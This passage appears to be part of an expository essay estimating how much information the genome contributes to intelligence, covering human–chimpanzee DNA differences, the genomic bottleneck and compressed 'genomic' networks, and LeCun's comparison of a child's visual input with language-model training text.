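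Another approach is to look for the changes that matter. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions*, think it likely that only a small fraction of the tens of millions of mutations between humans and chimpanzees contribute much to human traits. They identified 1,596 regions that changed unusually fast in the human lineage. Together these cover 1.7 million letters, or 0.05% of the genome, and would take about 425 kilobytes to write out in full. This is not a count of what makes people intelligent either, because some of the rapid change comes from the especially high mutation rate in these regions, and some of the regions are active in developing heart cells.

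The choice of animal can matter just as much. Smith suggests that most of the machinery for intelligence may already have been present in much earlier animals. In that case a mouse would be a better comparison than a chimpanzee, and his figures would rise by a factor of 5 to 15 or more. A factor of 15 would turn 81 kilobytes into 1.2 megabytes. Smith invites readers who draw the line between intelligent and unintelligent animals elsewhere to rescale his numbers.

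### Nielsen's count of letters

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen counts DNA letters instead of using the proteome. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he puts the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA at about 125 million of roughly three billion base pairs, or 250 million bits at two bits per base pair. Nobody knows how much of this difference concerns the brain, so he assumes half for the sake of argument. That leaves 125 million bits, as much information as 25 million words of English, or about thirty King James Bibles.

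Nielsen's two bits per letter cover the new letters but not their positions, which a list of changes also needs. The chimpanzee genome project counted 35 million single-letter changes and 5 million insertions and deletions. Giving the positions of these 40 million changes among three billion letters takes about 300 million bits, more than Nielsen's total.

But most of the changes probably do nothing. To check his proteome figures, Smith made a similar count but kept only 2% of the changes, assuming that the rest fall in junk DNA. At ten bits per change, this gives 8 million bits, which he reduced to between 2 and 4 million by leaving out changes outside genes or changes in the chimpanzee lineage. Estimates of the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's range from Smith's 48,000 bits to Nielsen's 125 million, a factor of 2,600.

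Nielsen concluded from his number that a group of specialists could perhaps understand that much information between them, and that people ought one day to grasp the basic principles of the brain's architecture. He didn't expect anyone to write an artificial intelligence in a thousand lines of code. He also saw the count's main weakness, which is that chimpanzees are impressive thinkers too. If the human brain is a minor upgrade of theirs, most of what matters is in the DNA the two species share. Nielsen guessed that the most interesting principles were in the genetic difference, but admitted that he was siding with "conventional human chauvinism" for lack of a better argument.

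### How much selection could have added

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives a reason to think that the human brain is only a minor upgrade on other primates' brains. Worden measures information by how far selection narrows the range of traits in a population, so a species that goes from half blue-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit. If each pair of parents has N offspring, selection can add at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, spread over all traits. Worden allows the brain a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, which gives roughly 10 million bits for any animal brain. The human brain has been growing rapidly for only about two million years, less than 1% of that time. He concludes that at most a few percent of its design is new, and that language must rely mainly on abilities that other primates already had.

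Even if the brain alone gained a full bit per generation, the roughly 300,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees would add at most 300,000 bits, or about 38 kilobytes. This falls between Smith's two figures, although Worden's bits don't measure program length.

Worden's speed limit is disputed. In a model by the physicist David MacKay, each gene adds a little to fitness, sex mixes the parents' genes, and the fitter half of the offspring survive. A population can then gain about √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits, so a genome of 100 million bits could gain about 10,000. Worden objects that fitness is more like a product than a sum, because a chain of reactions fails if any one of its enzymes does. But multiplication alone doesn't restore his limit, since ranking offspring by a product gives the same fitter half as ranking them by the sum of the factors'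 logarithms. He needs the stronger claim that a complex organ works only when nearly every detail is right. That is plausible for some changes to a brain, but less so for a change in its size.

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, combined a limit of one bit per generation with the rate of copying errors and concluded that the meaningful DNA in a human must fit in 25 megabytes. When he simulated a population that reproduces sexually, the result did not match his calculation, and he advised readers not to cite the calculation.

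### A patch to a working ape

Smith and Nielsen were both estimating a conditional complexity, K(human|ape). A bound on the human version alone would also have to include K(ape), which their figures leave out. Similarly, a software update may be only a few kilobytes, but it is useless without the program it updates.

Some of these patches are tiny. HARE5 is an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that controls when and how strongly cells use a gene. It is about 1,200 letters long, and *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* counts 10 changes on the human side since the two lineages split and 6 on the chimpanzee side. Specifying where HARE5 is and which 16 letters to change takes about 22 bytes.

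*Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes how Boyd and colleagues gave some mice the human version of a DNA sequence and others the chimpanzee version, each attached to a mouse gene that affects how the cortex develops. The mice with the human version grew a larger neocortex, although the experiment didn't control for where in the genome the added DNA landed. The 22 bytes had this effect in an embryo that was already growing a cortex. Similarly, a 26-byte change can improve a language model, but only one that is already trained.

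HARE5 belongs to a group of about 3,000 regions that stayed much the same in other species but changed quickly in humans. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* notes that 96% of these regions lie outside protein-coding DNA. This fits a proposal, mentioned in *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution*, that much of human-specific biology comes from using shared genes differently. Such a change takes few bits because the genes are already there.

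### Smith's short program and its running time

Smith did not conclude that artificial intelligence would be easy. In a companion paper, *Mathematical definition of "intelligence"* (2006), he defines an intelligence test as a pair of programs, one that sets problems and one that scores the answers. He then describes a universal program that eventually does as well on any such test as any efficient competitor. It works through all possible efficient programs, keeps track of which would have scored best so far, and uses that one to answer the next problem.

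The code for this is short enough to write out in full, but the time it needs to match a competitor grows exponentially with the length of the competitor's code. For a competitor of 6 kilobytes, it needs roughly 2^48,000 steps, a number with over 14,000 digits. Smith argues that no method can do better in the worst case, because a method that did could also break standard ciphers. In the abstract of the first paper, he suggests that creating an AI may require "a very large search over configurations".

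Smith was less careful when he compared his bounds of 6 and 81 kilobytes with the sizes of existing software. An experimental AI program called Hayek takes 75 kilobytes, and the linguistic principles in a language parser take 22. Because both sizes fall within the bounds, Smith thought their designers might be roughly right about how intelligence works. But a 16-kilobyte program on his list that cuts polygons into triangles also falls within them, so size alone is weak evidence for this.

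### A bacterium that engineers could not design

The blog post *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* uses the gut bacterium E. coli to argue that something can have a short specification and still be too hard for humans to design. The bacterium's genome is about 1.25 megabytes, yet it specifies a machine that feeds, repairs and copies itself, which engineers could not design from scratch. So even if the genetic changes from ape to human amount to only a few kilobytes, their size is no evidence that anyone could write them.

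Compactness can make design harder. Engineers like to divide a machine into parts they can work on separately, but the parts of a small genome often do several jobs. Smith's table of genomes includes the hepatitis B virus, which has only 4,800 bits and four genes, all of which overlap. Changing a letter to improve one protein may therefore damage another. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with just 473 genes. Their first attempt, based largely on existing biological knowledge, did not produce a living cell. They succeeded by finding out which pieces of an existing genome they could remove, and still did not know what 149 of the remaining genes did.

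Commenters objected to comparing the sizes of genomes and source code. They pointed out that programmers write source code uncompressed, so its length reveals little about whether a program is more complex than an organism, and that genes alone don't determine what an adult brain has learned. Both are good reasons not to rank brains and programs by size. Neither undermines the E. coli example, which involves no such ranking and concerns a bacterium that learns very little during its life. Although the genome is useless without a cell to read it, engineers have as many E. coli cells as they want, and this has not enabled them to write the genome.

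Design has begun to work for smaller genomes that rely on an existing cell. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) describes the first complete AI-designed genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. A team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models of DNA to generate thousands of candidates, then synthesised 285 of them. Sixteen produced viruses that reproduced and killed E. coli, and some beat the natural virus phiX174 in direct competition. The genome of phiX174 is about 1.3 kilobytes long, roughly 1/900 the length of E. coli's. Smith had remarked that one could regard such a short genome as "cheating", because the virus takes over the bacterium's machinery to reproduce.

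## Why the genome cannot list the brain's connections

Kurzweil, Smith and Nielsen assumed that a genome of under a gigabyte can specify a working brain. But a list of the brain's connections would be several hundred thousand times longer than the genome. Some people conclude from this mismatch that most of the mind must come from experience, and others that the genome must hold compact rules for wiring a brain.

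### The length of the list

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated how long a list of the brain's connections would be. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least a thousand synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so naming the targets of all 10¹⁴ synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome's three billion letters hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, so the list is some 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador rounds this up to "at least six orders of magnitude". If only the tenth of the genome that selection preserves is counted, the list is six million times too long.

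A more compact list would still be far too long for the genome. The order of a neuron's thousand targets doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves about 8.5 bits per synapse. If each neuron could also connect only to the nearest 100,000 neurons, about eight bits per synapse would be enough. The list would then take 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, more than 100,000 times what the genome holds, and it would leave out how strong each synapse is.

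The genome of the worm C. elegans is large enough to list its brain's connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that the worm has only 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for each possible connection has about 91,000 bits. Its genome holds 200 million bits. The wiring is also nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain, so the genome could in effect contain the whole table, although this doesn't prove that it does. The human genome is only about thirty times as large as the worm's, but a description of the human brain's wiring is about forty billion times as large.

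### Ehrlich's gene shortage

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in *Human Natures* (2000) that human genes are too few to control behaviour. "Evolution and the football hooligan", a review of the book in *Times Higher Education*, repeats his figure of about a billion nerve connections per gene. For a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, that ratio implies 100,000 genes, a common estimate at the time. The present count is about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which gives five billion connections per gene.

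Ehrlich and Feldman (2003), in *Genes and Cultures*, call this the "gene shortage" and give it as perhaps the most important reason to doubt that genetic variation explains much of why people behave differently. They write that humans have about three times as many genes as fruit flies, and that it is hard to credit a few extra genes with the human ability to compose sonatas and build hydrogen bombs.

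The number of genes is a poor measure of what a genome can specify. As the French Académie des sciences notes, mice and humans have about the same number of protein-coding genes. Genes also work in combination, and a cell that can switch each of 300 genes on or off has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A shortage of genes is weak evidence about differences between people, because specifying a difference takes far less DNA than specifying the thing that differs. The 22 bytes of change in HARE5, for example, altered the size of a mouse's cortex.

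Ehrlich and Feldman considered the reply that a handful of genes could shape millions of behaviours, just as a handful control the plan of the body. They argue, without relying on counting, that if a few genes controlled everything people do, behaviour would be very stereotyped, and evolution would struggle to change one habit without disturbing the others. They compare the genes to a stream that feeds a river delta, where a change in the stream affects every branch, while a big rock thrown into one branch affects mainly that branch.

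This is a real difficulty, since most genes do several jobs, but evolution has sometimes overcome it. Closely related species of mice dig very different burrows. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes old-field mice, which dig long burrows with an emergency exit. Old-field pups raised from birth by deer mice, which dig simpler burrows, still grow up to dig like their genetic parents.

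The left and right sides of the body grow alike largely because the same genes are at work in both, so the body doesn't need separate genes for each side. This kind of reuse lets a small genome build far more than it could list. It also undercuts another of Ehrlich and Feldman's examples, in which they write that there aren't enough genes to govern each column of cells in a growing child, with some for the right side of the spine and some for the left.

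### Rules instead of a list

The psychologist Gary Marcus took the opposite view from Ehrlich. In *How can a small number of genes build a complex mental machine* (2002), he borrows Richard Dawkins's comparison of DNA to a recipe, which describes how to make something without containing a picture of it. One of his examples is pax-6, a gene whose protein switches on other genes, which switch on still others, until about 2,500 genes are building an eye. When the biologist Walter Gehring triggered pax-6 in a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there. Specifying an eye in a new place took very little information because the genome already contained the instructions for making one.

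His other example shows how an inborn rule can replace a large store of facts. The indigo bunting, a North American songbird, finds its direction by the stars, but its genome is too small to hold a star atlas. Stephen Emlen raised buntings in a planetarium. Those that never saw stars pointed in random directions, while those that saw a sky rotating around Betelgeuse instead of the pole star behaved as though Betelgeuse marked north. So the birds are born with a way of finding the point around which the sky turns, and they learn the rest by watching the sky.

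A journal review of *The Birth of the Mind*, Marcus's 2004 book on the subject, says that he set out to answer two arguments, Ehrlich's and the claim that genes can't matter much because a young brain is so flexible. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus replies that evidence of rewiring by experience is not evidence against wiring before it. He notes that over 90% of human genes are active in the developing brain, which suggests that Kurzweil's estimate of half was too low. He also cites an experiment in which the newborn brain kept its basic structure even without any signalling across synapses. Lachi and colleagues report that fish that had all neural activity blocked during development could swim and respond to what they saw as soon as the block ended.

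Zador called the mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". His claim is stronger than Marcus's, since he holds that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. A spider is ready to hunt when it is born, and a colt walks within hours, before either could have learned much by trial and error. Zador sees evolution as an outer loop of learning that stores its results in wiring rules, and each animal's own learning as an inner loop. He accepts that humans may spend more time learning than any other animal.

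### What the count rules out

If the egg, the surroundings and chance events are held fixed, a genome of n bits can produce at most 2ⁿ different brains. There are around 2 to the power of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ ways to wire a brain, so the genome can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Some of the wirings it can produce are still huge. Zador gives the example of a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which one short rule can specify for any number of neurons. He adds that such a nervous system would probably not be very interesting.

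The count thus shows that the genome cannot specify wiring that has no pattern. Whether genes or experience matter more depends on how much pattern there is in the wiring that makes a brain work, which the count does not measure.

Even if the genome can't list the brain's connections, it doesn't follow that the environment supplies them, because learning also provides too little information. Smith's highest estimate of what a person remembers from the senses is 10 trillion bits, less than a three-hundredth of the list's size. His figures come mostly from tests of memory for things like text, and gradual learning in sight or movement may store more. But if they are even roughly right, most of the detail in the wiring comes from neither genes nor experience and must be repetition or accident.

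The relevant evidence comes from experiments like those with the fish and the foster pups, which show that a genome can produce complex behaviour with little or no learning in those species. In many cases, though, the effects of the genome and of learning are hard to separate. For example, rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus, a part of the brain used in navigation, the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to form such maps is inborn, but each map's contents depend on the place.

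### How a growing brain unpacks the genome

Neurons come in types, and a rule about how two types connect applies to every pair of neurons of those types. Suppose a brain has 3,000 types, and one byte stores the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of another. A table covering every pair of types would take nine million bytes, which would fit several times over into the preserved tenth of the genome. But the table gives only a probability for each pair of types and doesn't specify which individual neurons connect.

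Molecules on the surface of neurons allow finer rules, because a growing nerve fibre can recognise its target by them. *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* treats a neuron's molecules as a barcode in which each bit records whether a particular molecule is present. With five-bit barcodes, one rule might connect every neuron whose code starts with 101 to every neuron whose code starts with 110. Four barcodes match each half of the rule, so it makes 16 connections.

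This compression increases with the size of the network. Barcodes of 37 bits are enough to tell 10¹¹ neurons apart. A rule specifies whether each of the 74 bits in a pair of barcodes must be 1, must be 0 or can be either, which takes 117 bits. A rule that fixes 20 bits in each barcode specifies 17 billion connections. The genome doesn't have to store the barcodes either, because a cell's ancestry and its position in the embryo determine which molecules it makes.

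Repeating a circuit saves more information. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit with small variations, and Zador notes that the areas for sight and hearing have quite similar wiring. A genome that describes the circuit once needs only a little more information to have it copied a million times.

Cell types, molecular matching and repeated modules add no information beyond what the genome already contains. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to the compressed code inside a generative model, a neural network that produces new examples like those it learned from. In their comparison, evolution encodes the information and development decodes it.

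Noise adds to the information needed to describe an individual brain. Nine-banded armadillos give birth to genetically identical quadruplets, and Lachi and colleagues cite evidence that small random differences in gene activity early in development have lasting effects on them. In fruit flies, random differences in the wiring of one group of neurons affect how individual flies orient themselves towards objects. These differences aren't part of the design, so a bound on the information needed to specify a working brain can leave them out. The information an animal gets from experience is different because it is about the animal's surroundings.

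### The egg, the womb and marks on DNA

In Stanford Magazine's *Inquiring Minds* (2000), Ehrlich says genes are "about as self-replicating as a printed page lying in a copying machine". A child inherits an egg cell along with the genes, so the egg might hold part of the brain's design that a count of DNA letters would leave out.

The egg probably adds little information beyond its DNA. The mother's DNA already encodes the egg's proteins, so what remains is mainly the amount and location of each substance. Smith allowed five bits for each starting amount, which comes to about 21 kilobytes in his smaller model and 260 in his larger one. The locations would add some more.

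Cells also attach chemical marks, called epigenetic marks, to DNA, and these influence which genes the cells use. The best-known kind can occur at about 28 million sites in the human genome. At one bit a site, the whole pattern would take 3.5 million bytes, less than half a per cent of the genome's size. This is not a strict bound, because there are other kinds of mark. Most of the pattern doesn't pass from parent to child, because the early embryo erases most of the marks and its cells make new ones as they specialise.

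Conditions in the womb can change a brain a great deal. Ehrlich and Feldman suggest that different positions in the womb may have started the differences between the Dionne quintuplets, five sisters with identical genomes. But a large effect doesn't require much information. A severe lack of iodine during pregnancy can badly damage a child's brain, but the presence or absence of iodine is close to a single bit. Ducklings grow inside a shell instead of a womb, with little from outside except warmth and air, and can swim almost as soon as they hatch.

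These figures leave out the length of the decoder, which is as unknown here as it was for Kurzweil.

### A small network that writes a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. Three of them, Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador, had described the method in a 2021 preprint with the same title.

They used artificial neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers to each other and each connection has a weight that sets its strength. A large network does the task. A small "genomic" network takes the labels of two units in the large one and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it for every pair fills in all the weights. The labels are strings of bits that stand for molecules on a neuron's surface. The training goes like this:

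1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the weights that result.
3. Put the genomic network's output in place of the large network's weights.
4. Train the large network again from there, and repeat the cycle (500 times for the image tasks).

At the end, the genomic network fills in the large network once more. The researchers test the large network on new examples without further training and call the result its innate performance. The compression ratio is the number of parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) in the large network divided by the number in the genomic one.

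| Task | Parameters in large network | Compression | Before training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 1.37 million | 92 | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 1.37 million | 361 | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | 492 | close to trained score | – |
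| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 6,092 | 4.9 | close to trained score | – |

Random guessing is 10% accurate on either image task. Shuffling the generated weights among the digit network's connections reduced its accuracy to that level. The genomic network had therefore captured where the weights belong, as well as their typical sizes.

The compression ratios are less impressive than they look, because trained networks contain many parameters they barely need. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that a standard method can remove 90% of a network's parameters with minimal loss of accuracy. The BeamRider network kept an excellent score at about 3,500-fold compression, but in that game training had only doubled the score of a network with random weights.

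In *DNA to AI*, the laboratory's announcement of the results, Diamond puts the brain's own compression at 400,000-fold, more than a hundred times the best of these ratios. The method could in principle go that far. The labels need only one more bit each time the number of units doubles, so the smallest possible genomic network grows very slowly. A very large network can therefore have a very short description, but it may not be any good at its task.

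Finding the short description also took more work than ordinary training. For the digits, the 500 cycles add up to about 83 passes through the training images, compared with about 20 for an ordinarily trained network. For CIFAR-10, they add up to 5,000 passes. The researchers also had to phase in the genomic network's output for CIFAR-10, because the large network couldn't learn at all with the weights it received at first.

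The search had an advantage over evolution because in each cycle the genomic network learned directly from the weights the large network had acquired, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues say that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that the overall effect is similar to Darwinian evolution.

### Transfer to new tasks

Zador suggested that a small genome might be an advantage because it forces evolution to keep general wiring rules and drop details that fit only one situation. If so, a compressed network should adapt well to a new task.

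In their first test, Shuvaev and colleagues took the network generated for handwritten digits and trained it to recognise pictures of clothing. The test failed, because the network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights, as though it first had to forget the digits. They attributed the failure to the simplicity of both tasks.

Transfer from CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. Copying all nine layers of a trained network cut the training time from about 20 passes to one, and layers from the genomic network did equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. When only the first layer was transferred, the genomic network's version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Early layers pick up simple features that many kinds of pictures share. The last two layers are more specific to the original categories,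 and transferring only those made learning slower than starting from scratch.

HalfCheetah gave the most interesting result, although the compression was slight. Ordinary networks often learned to move by tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks compressed by the genomic method ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much faster, because the ordinary networks' ways of moving no longer worked and had to be unlearned. This supports Zador's idea in one small simulation.

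Zador had also hoped that the bottleneck would produce networks that learn quickly. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started with higher scores but improved at the same rate as the others. Language models start from random weights, so inborn wiring doesn't seem necessary for conversation or mathematics when there is enough text to learn from.

### Noisy genomes and other wiring rules

Lachi and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with random ones. Their genome sorts units into types and stores, for each pair of types, the average strength of the connections and how much they vary. A program draws each weight at random using those two values, so one genome yields many different networks. On the two image tasks, these networks did worse than those built by fixed rules when compression was mild, but better when it was strong.

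Lachi and colleagues also used noisy genomes to control a simulated four-legged "ant". With 128 types (no compression), the untrained networks earned about 75% of an ordinary trained network's reward. Performance declined gradually with fewer types and then fell sharply at around 16. With 64 types, the randomly drawn networks did better on average than a single network with every weight set to its average value. They take this as a sign that noise in development can be useful, but they had optimised the genome for producing noisy networks, so this result is not very surprising.

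Noise also gave the networks different strengths. When a hundred networks from one genome each controlled a simulated robot, skill on rough ground was almost unrelated to skill on stairs (a correlation of 0.065). In an unpredictable environment, this variety makes it more likely that some individuals survive, although their offspring inherit the genome but not the wiring.

*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) reviews several other kinds of compact rule that researchers have tried. In one, Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities of connections between cell types, and obtained networks that could compute and control movement without training. In another, each of n neurons has a list of g gene activities, and a g × g table contains the interactions between genes. This replaces n² weights with 2ng + g² numbers, so a thousand neurons and 20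 genes need 40,400 numbers instead of a million.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes a modular network in which a small network generates only the connections between modules. Networks built this way needed fewer parameters than directly trained ones and were more robust to disturbances. The study used two tasks: telling whether a count is odd or even, and the simpler task of judging whether two signals match after a delay. Yet in the directly trained networks, the weights inside the modules were harder to compress for the simpler task. If this holds more widely, the size of a trained network's description does not reliably show even which of two tasks is harder.

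Testing such rules on real brains is harder. *Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* fits a wiring rule to part of a rat's cortex by searching for settings that reproduce measured connection statistics. It uses a model with about 554,000 neurons and over 5.5 billion synaptic sites. A rule can match these statistics and still get the individual connections wrong. The model also takes the neurons' shapes and positions from measurements, while a genome has to produce them.

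In *A differentiable model for optimizing the genetic drivers of synaptogenesis*, Boccato and colleagues went further towards biology by modelling how gene activity determines the number and strength of synapses between two neurons. They hope that engineers will one day use such models to program living neural circuits through their genes. One eLife reviewer called the model "conceptually disconnected from the biological problem" because the tests mostly used computer games, not measurements of neurons. Boccato and colleagues replied that, as far as they knew, no public dataset existed at the time for the test the reviewer wanted.

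## A child's sensory data compared with a language model's text

A child has to learn whatever the genome does not supply, and Yann LeCun has tried to estimate how much data is available for that learning. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, ran AI research at Meta for 12 years, and then founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models. He compares the amount of data that reaches a small child through the eyes with the amount of text used to train a language model, and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

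### LeCun's sum

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), reported the argument on 30 November 2026 with these numbers:

1. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes a token this is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100 (10¹⁴ bytes).
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
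3. The optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain.
4. Multiplying the last two gives 115 terabytes, about as much as the text.

In Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, LeCun explains the third number by saying that about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, each carrying about one byte a second. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* adds that a person would need about 400,000 years to read the language model's text.

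In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that the child receives 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. He has since cut the nerve's rate to a tenth and raised the amount of text fivefold, which eliminates the child's lead, but he still draws the same conclusion.

The grounds for the argument should at least have changed since 2024, when one could read it as a claim that language models had too little data. If a model and a child have now received equal amounts, a shortage of data can't explain why the model is unable to clear a dinner table. The argument needs a further premise, that video contains something important that text lacks. That may be true, but counting bytes doesn't show it.

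### The same four years at other stages

The total also depends on where along the visual system one counts. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the capacity of the cones, the eye's colour receptors, at 1.6 billion bits a second per eye. They put the optic nerve at no more than 100 million, and human behaviour at about 10. The neuroscience review *The restless brain* follows the visual stream further in, to the layer of the cortex that receives it and to conscious awareness. Here are their rates over the same 16,000 hours, with the rates per eye doubled:

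| Where one counts | Bits per second | Total by age four | Compared with 100 TB of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (*The restless brain*) | 10¹⁰ | 72,000 TB | 720 times as much |
| Cones (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 23,000 TB | 230 times as much |
| Optic nerves, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 2 × 10⁸ | 1,400 TB | 14 times as much |
| Optic nerves (LeCun) | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 115 TB | about the same |
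| Optic nerves (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 7 TB | 1/14 |
| Input layer of visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 72 GB | 1/1,400 |
| Awareness, upper estimate (*The restless brain*) | 100 | 720 MB | 1/140,000 |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 MB | 1/1,400,000 |

The largest total is a billion times the smallest. Even the three values for the optic nerves differ by a factor of 200, partly because they measure different things. Zheng and Meister assume that strong stimulation drives every fibre at 50 spikes a second, with two bits per spike. At two bits per spike, LeCun's one byte a second per fibre is only four spikes a second.

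Text can also be measured at different stages. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so LeCun's 100 terabytes would ideally compress to about 12 terabytes. Compressing the text but not the video makes the child's data look relatively larger, while comparing raw text with what reaches the visual cortex makes the model's look larger. If 12 terabytes of compressed text is compared with 72 megabytes of behaviour, the model has had about 170,000 times as much data as the child. Someone who started from that row would conclude that models have plenty of data and learn from it badly.

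### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's figure for behaviour comes from tasks where the possible outcomes can be counted. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at one bit per character is 10 bits a second. Blindfolded speedcubers study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record-holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits a second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards managed nearly 18. The rates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at 28 to 50 bits a second.

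These rates count only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the choice of key counts as information when someone types, but slight differences in how hard they press it do not. So 10 bits a second measures how fast a person chooses between outcomes, which can be very different from how fast they learn. For example, a typist who copies a report may remember almost none of it an hour later.

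Zheng and Meister nevertheless use the figure to bound what a person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Smith's estimate for reading, 5 bits a second, is of the same order of magnitude.

Zheng and Meister use an experiment on kittens to answer the objection that much visual learning is unconscious and never shows up as a choice. Researchers raised the kittens among vertical stripes, so that they saw edge orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Even a kitten that learned the new range perfectly gained only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Other general features of scenes, such as the mix of colours, also take few bits to describe. They are much the same across the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately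 for each point.

Two bits is a fair count for the angle of stripes, but the example leaves out the faces, objects and places that children also learn to recognise. These needn't add up to much either: 5,000 faces, at a generous kilobyte each, would take 5 megabytes. Motor skills are harder to estimate, and nobody has measured everything a child learns. But the 72 megabytes in the table's last row could be many times too low and still be a tiny fraction of what the optic nerve carries.

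### What the nerve can carry and what the child learns

The mathematician Claude Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the highest rate at which it can transmit information. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives the rate for a signal X that arrives as Y, over a time t:

R = [U(X) − U(X|Y)] / t

U(X) is the receiver's uncertainty about the signal beforehand, and U(X|Y) is what remains afterwards. The capacity C is the largest value R can take. What a child learns through the eyes must first arrive through the optic nerves, so

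information learned ≤ information transmitted ≤ C × t

Either gap can be very large. When a child stares at a blank wall for an hour, the capacity of the optic nerves stays the same, but the child gets almost no new information after the first moment. Much of what young children see is similarly redundant, since they see the same rooms and people every day and their two eyes receive nearly the same image. Indiana University's *The massive scale of daily-life input* describes a study in which ten infants and ten of their adult caregivers wore head cameras. In 70 hours of recordings, the infants' views contained more simple patterns and high-contrast edges than the adults' did.

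Redundancy helps a learner, though. A learner can predict what a falling cup will do only because falling cups behave alike, and repeated examples make the rule easier to find. LeCun concedes that video is redundant but, according to The Next Web, still considers it dense with information about how the world works. Television static, by contrast, has no redundancy, and it could fill a channel to capacity for four years without teaching the viewer anything.

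LeCun's own research is a reason to distrust the raw count. He told Fridman that when a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of the carpet. Systems that try to predict every pixel therefore learn poor representations of what they see. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts only a more abstract description of each scene. It is meant to ignore unpredictable details, which take up many of the bytes in his comparison.

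Meta has also trained a system, V-JEPA 2, on more video than any child sees. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of the June 2025 paper, which reports training on over a million hours of internet video. That is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The system became good at recognising movements and anticipating people's actions. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could make robot arms pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. This is impressive, but well short of what a four-year-old can do. The result shows that matching a child's hours of video is not enough to match the child's abilities, but it doesn't refute LeCun's view that AI must learn from the world, because a system watching internet video can't reach out and move anything.

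Learning methods also get more from some bytes than others. In an interview with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, LeCun recalls that he focused on video because he believed a system that could learn from it could do everything. Learning by prediction turned out to be much harder with video than with text.

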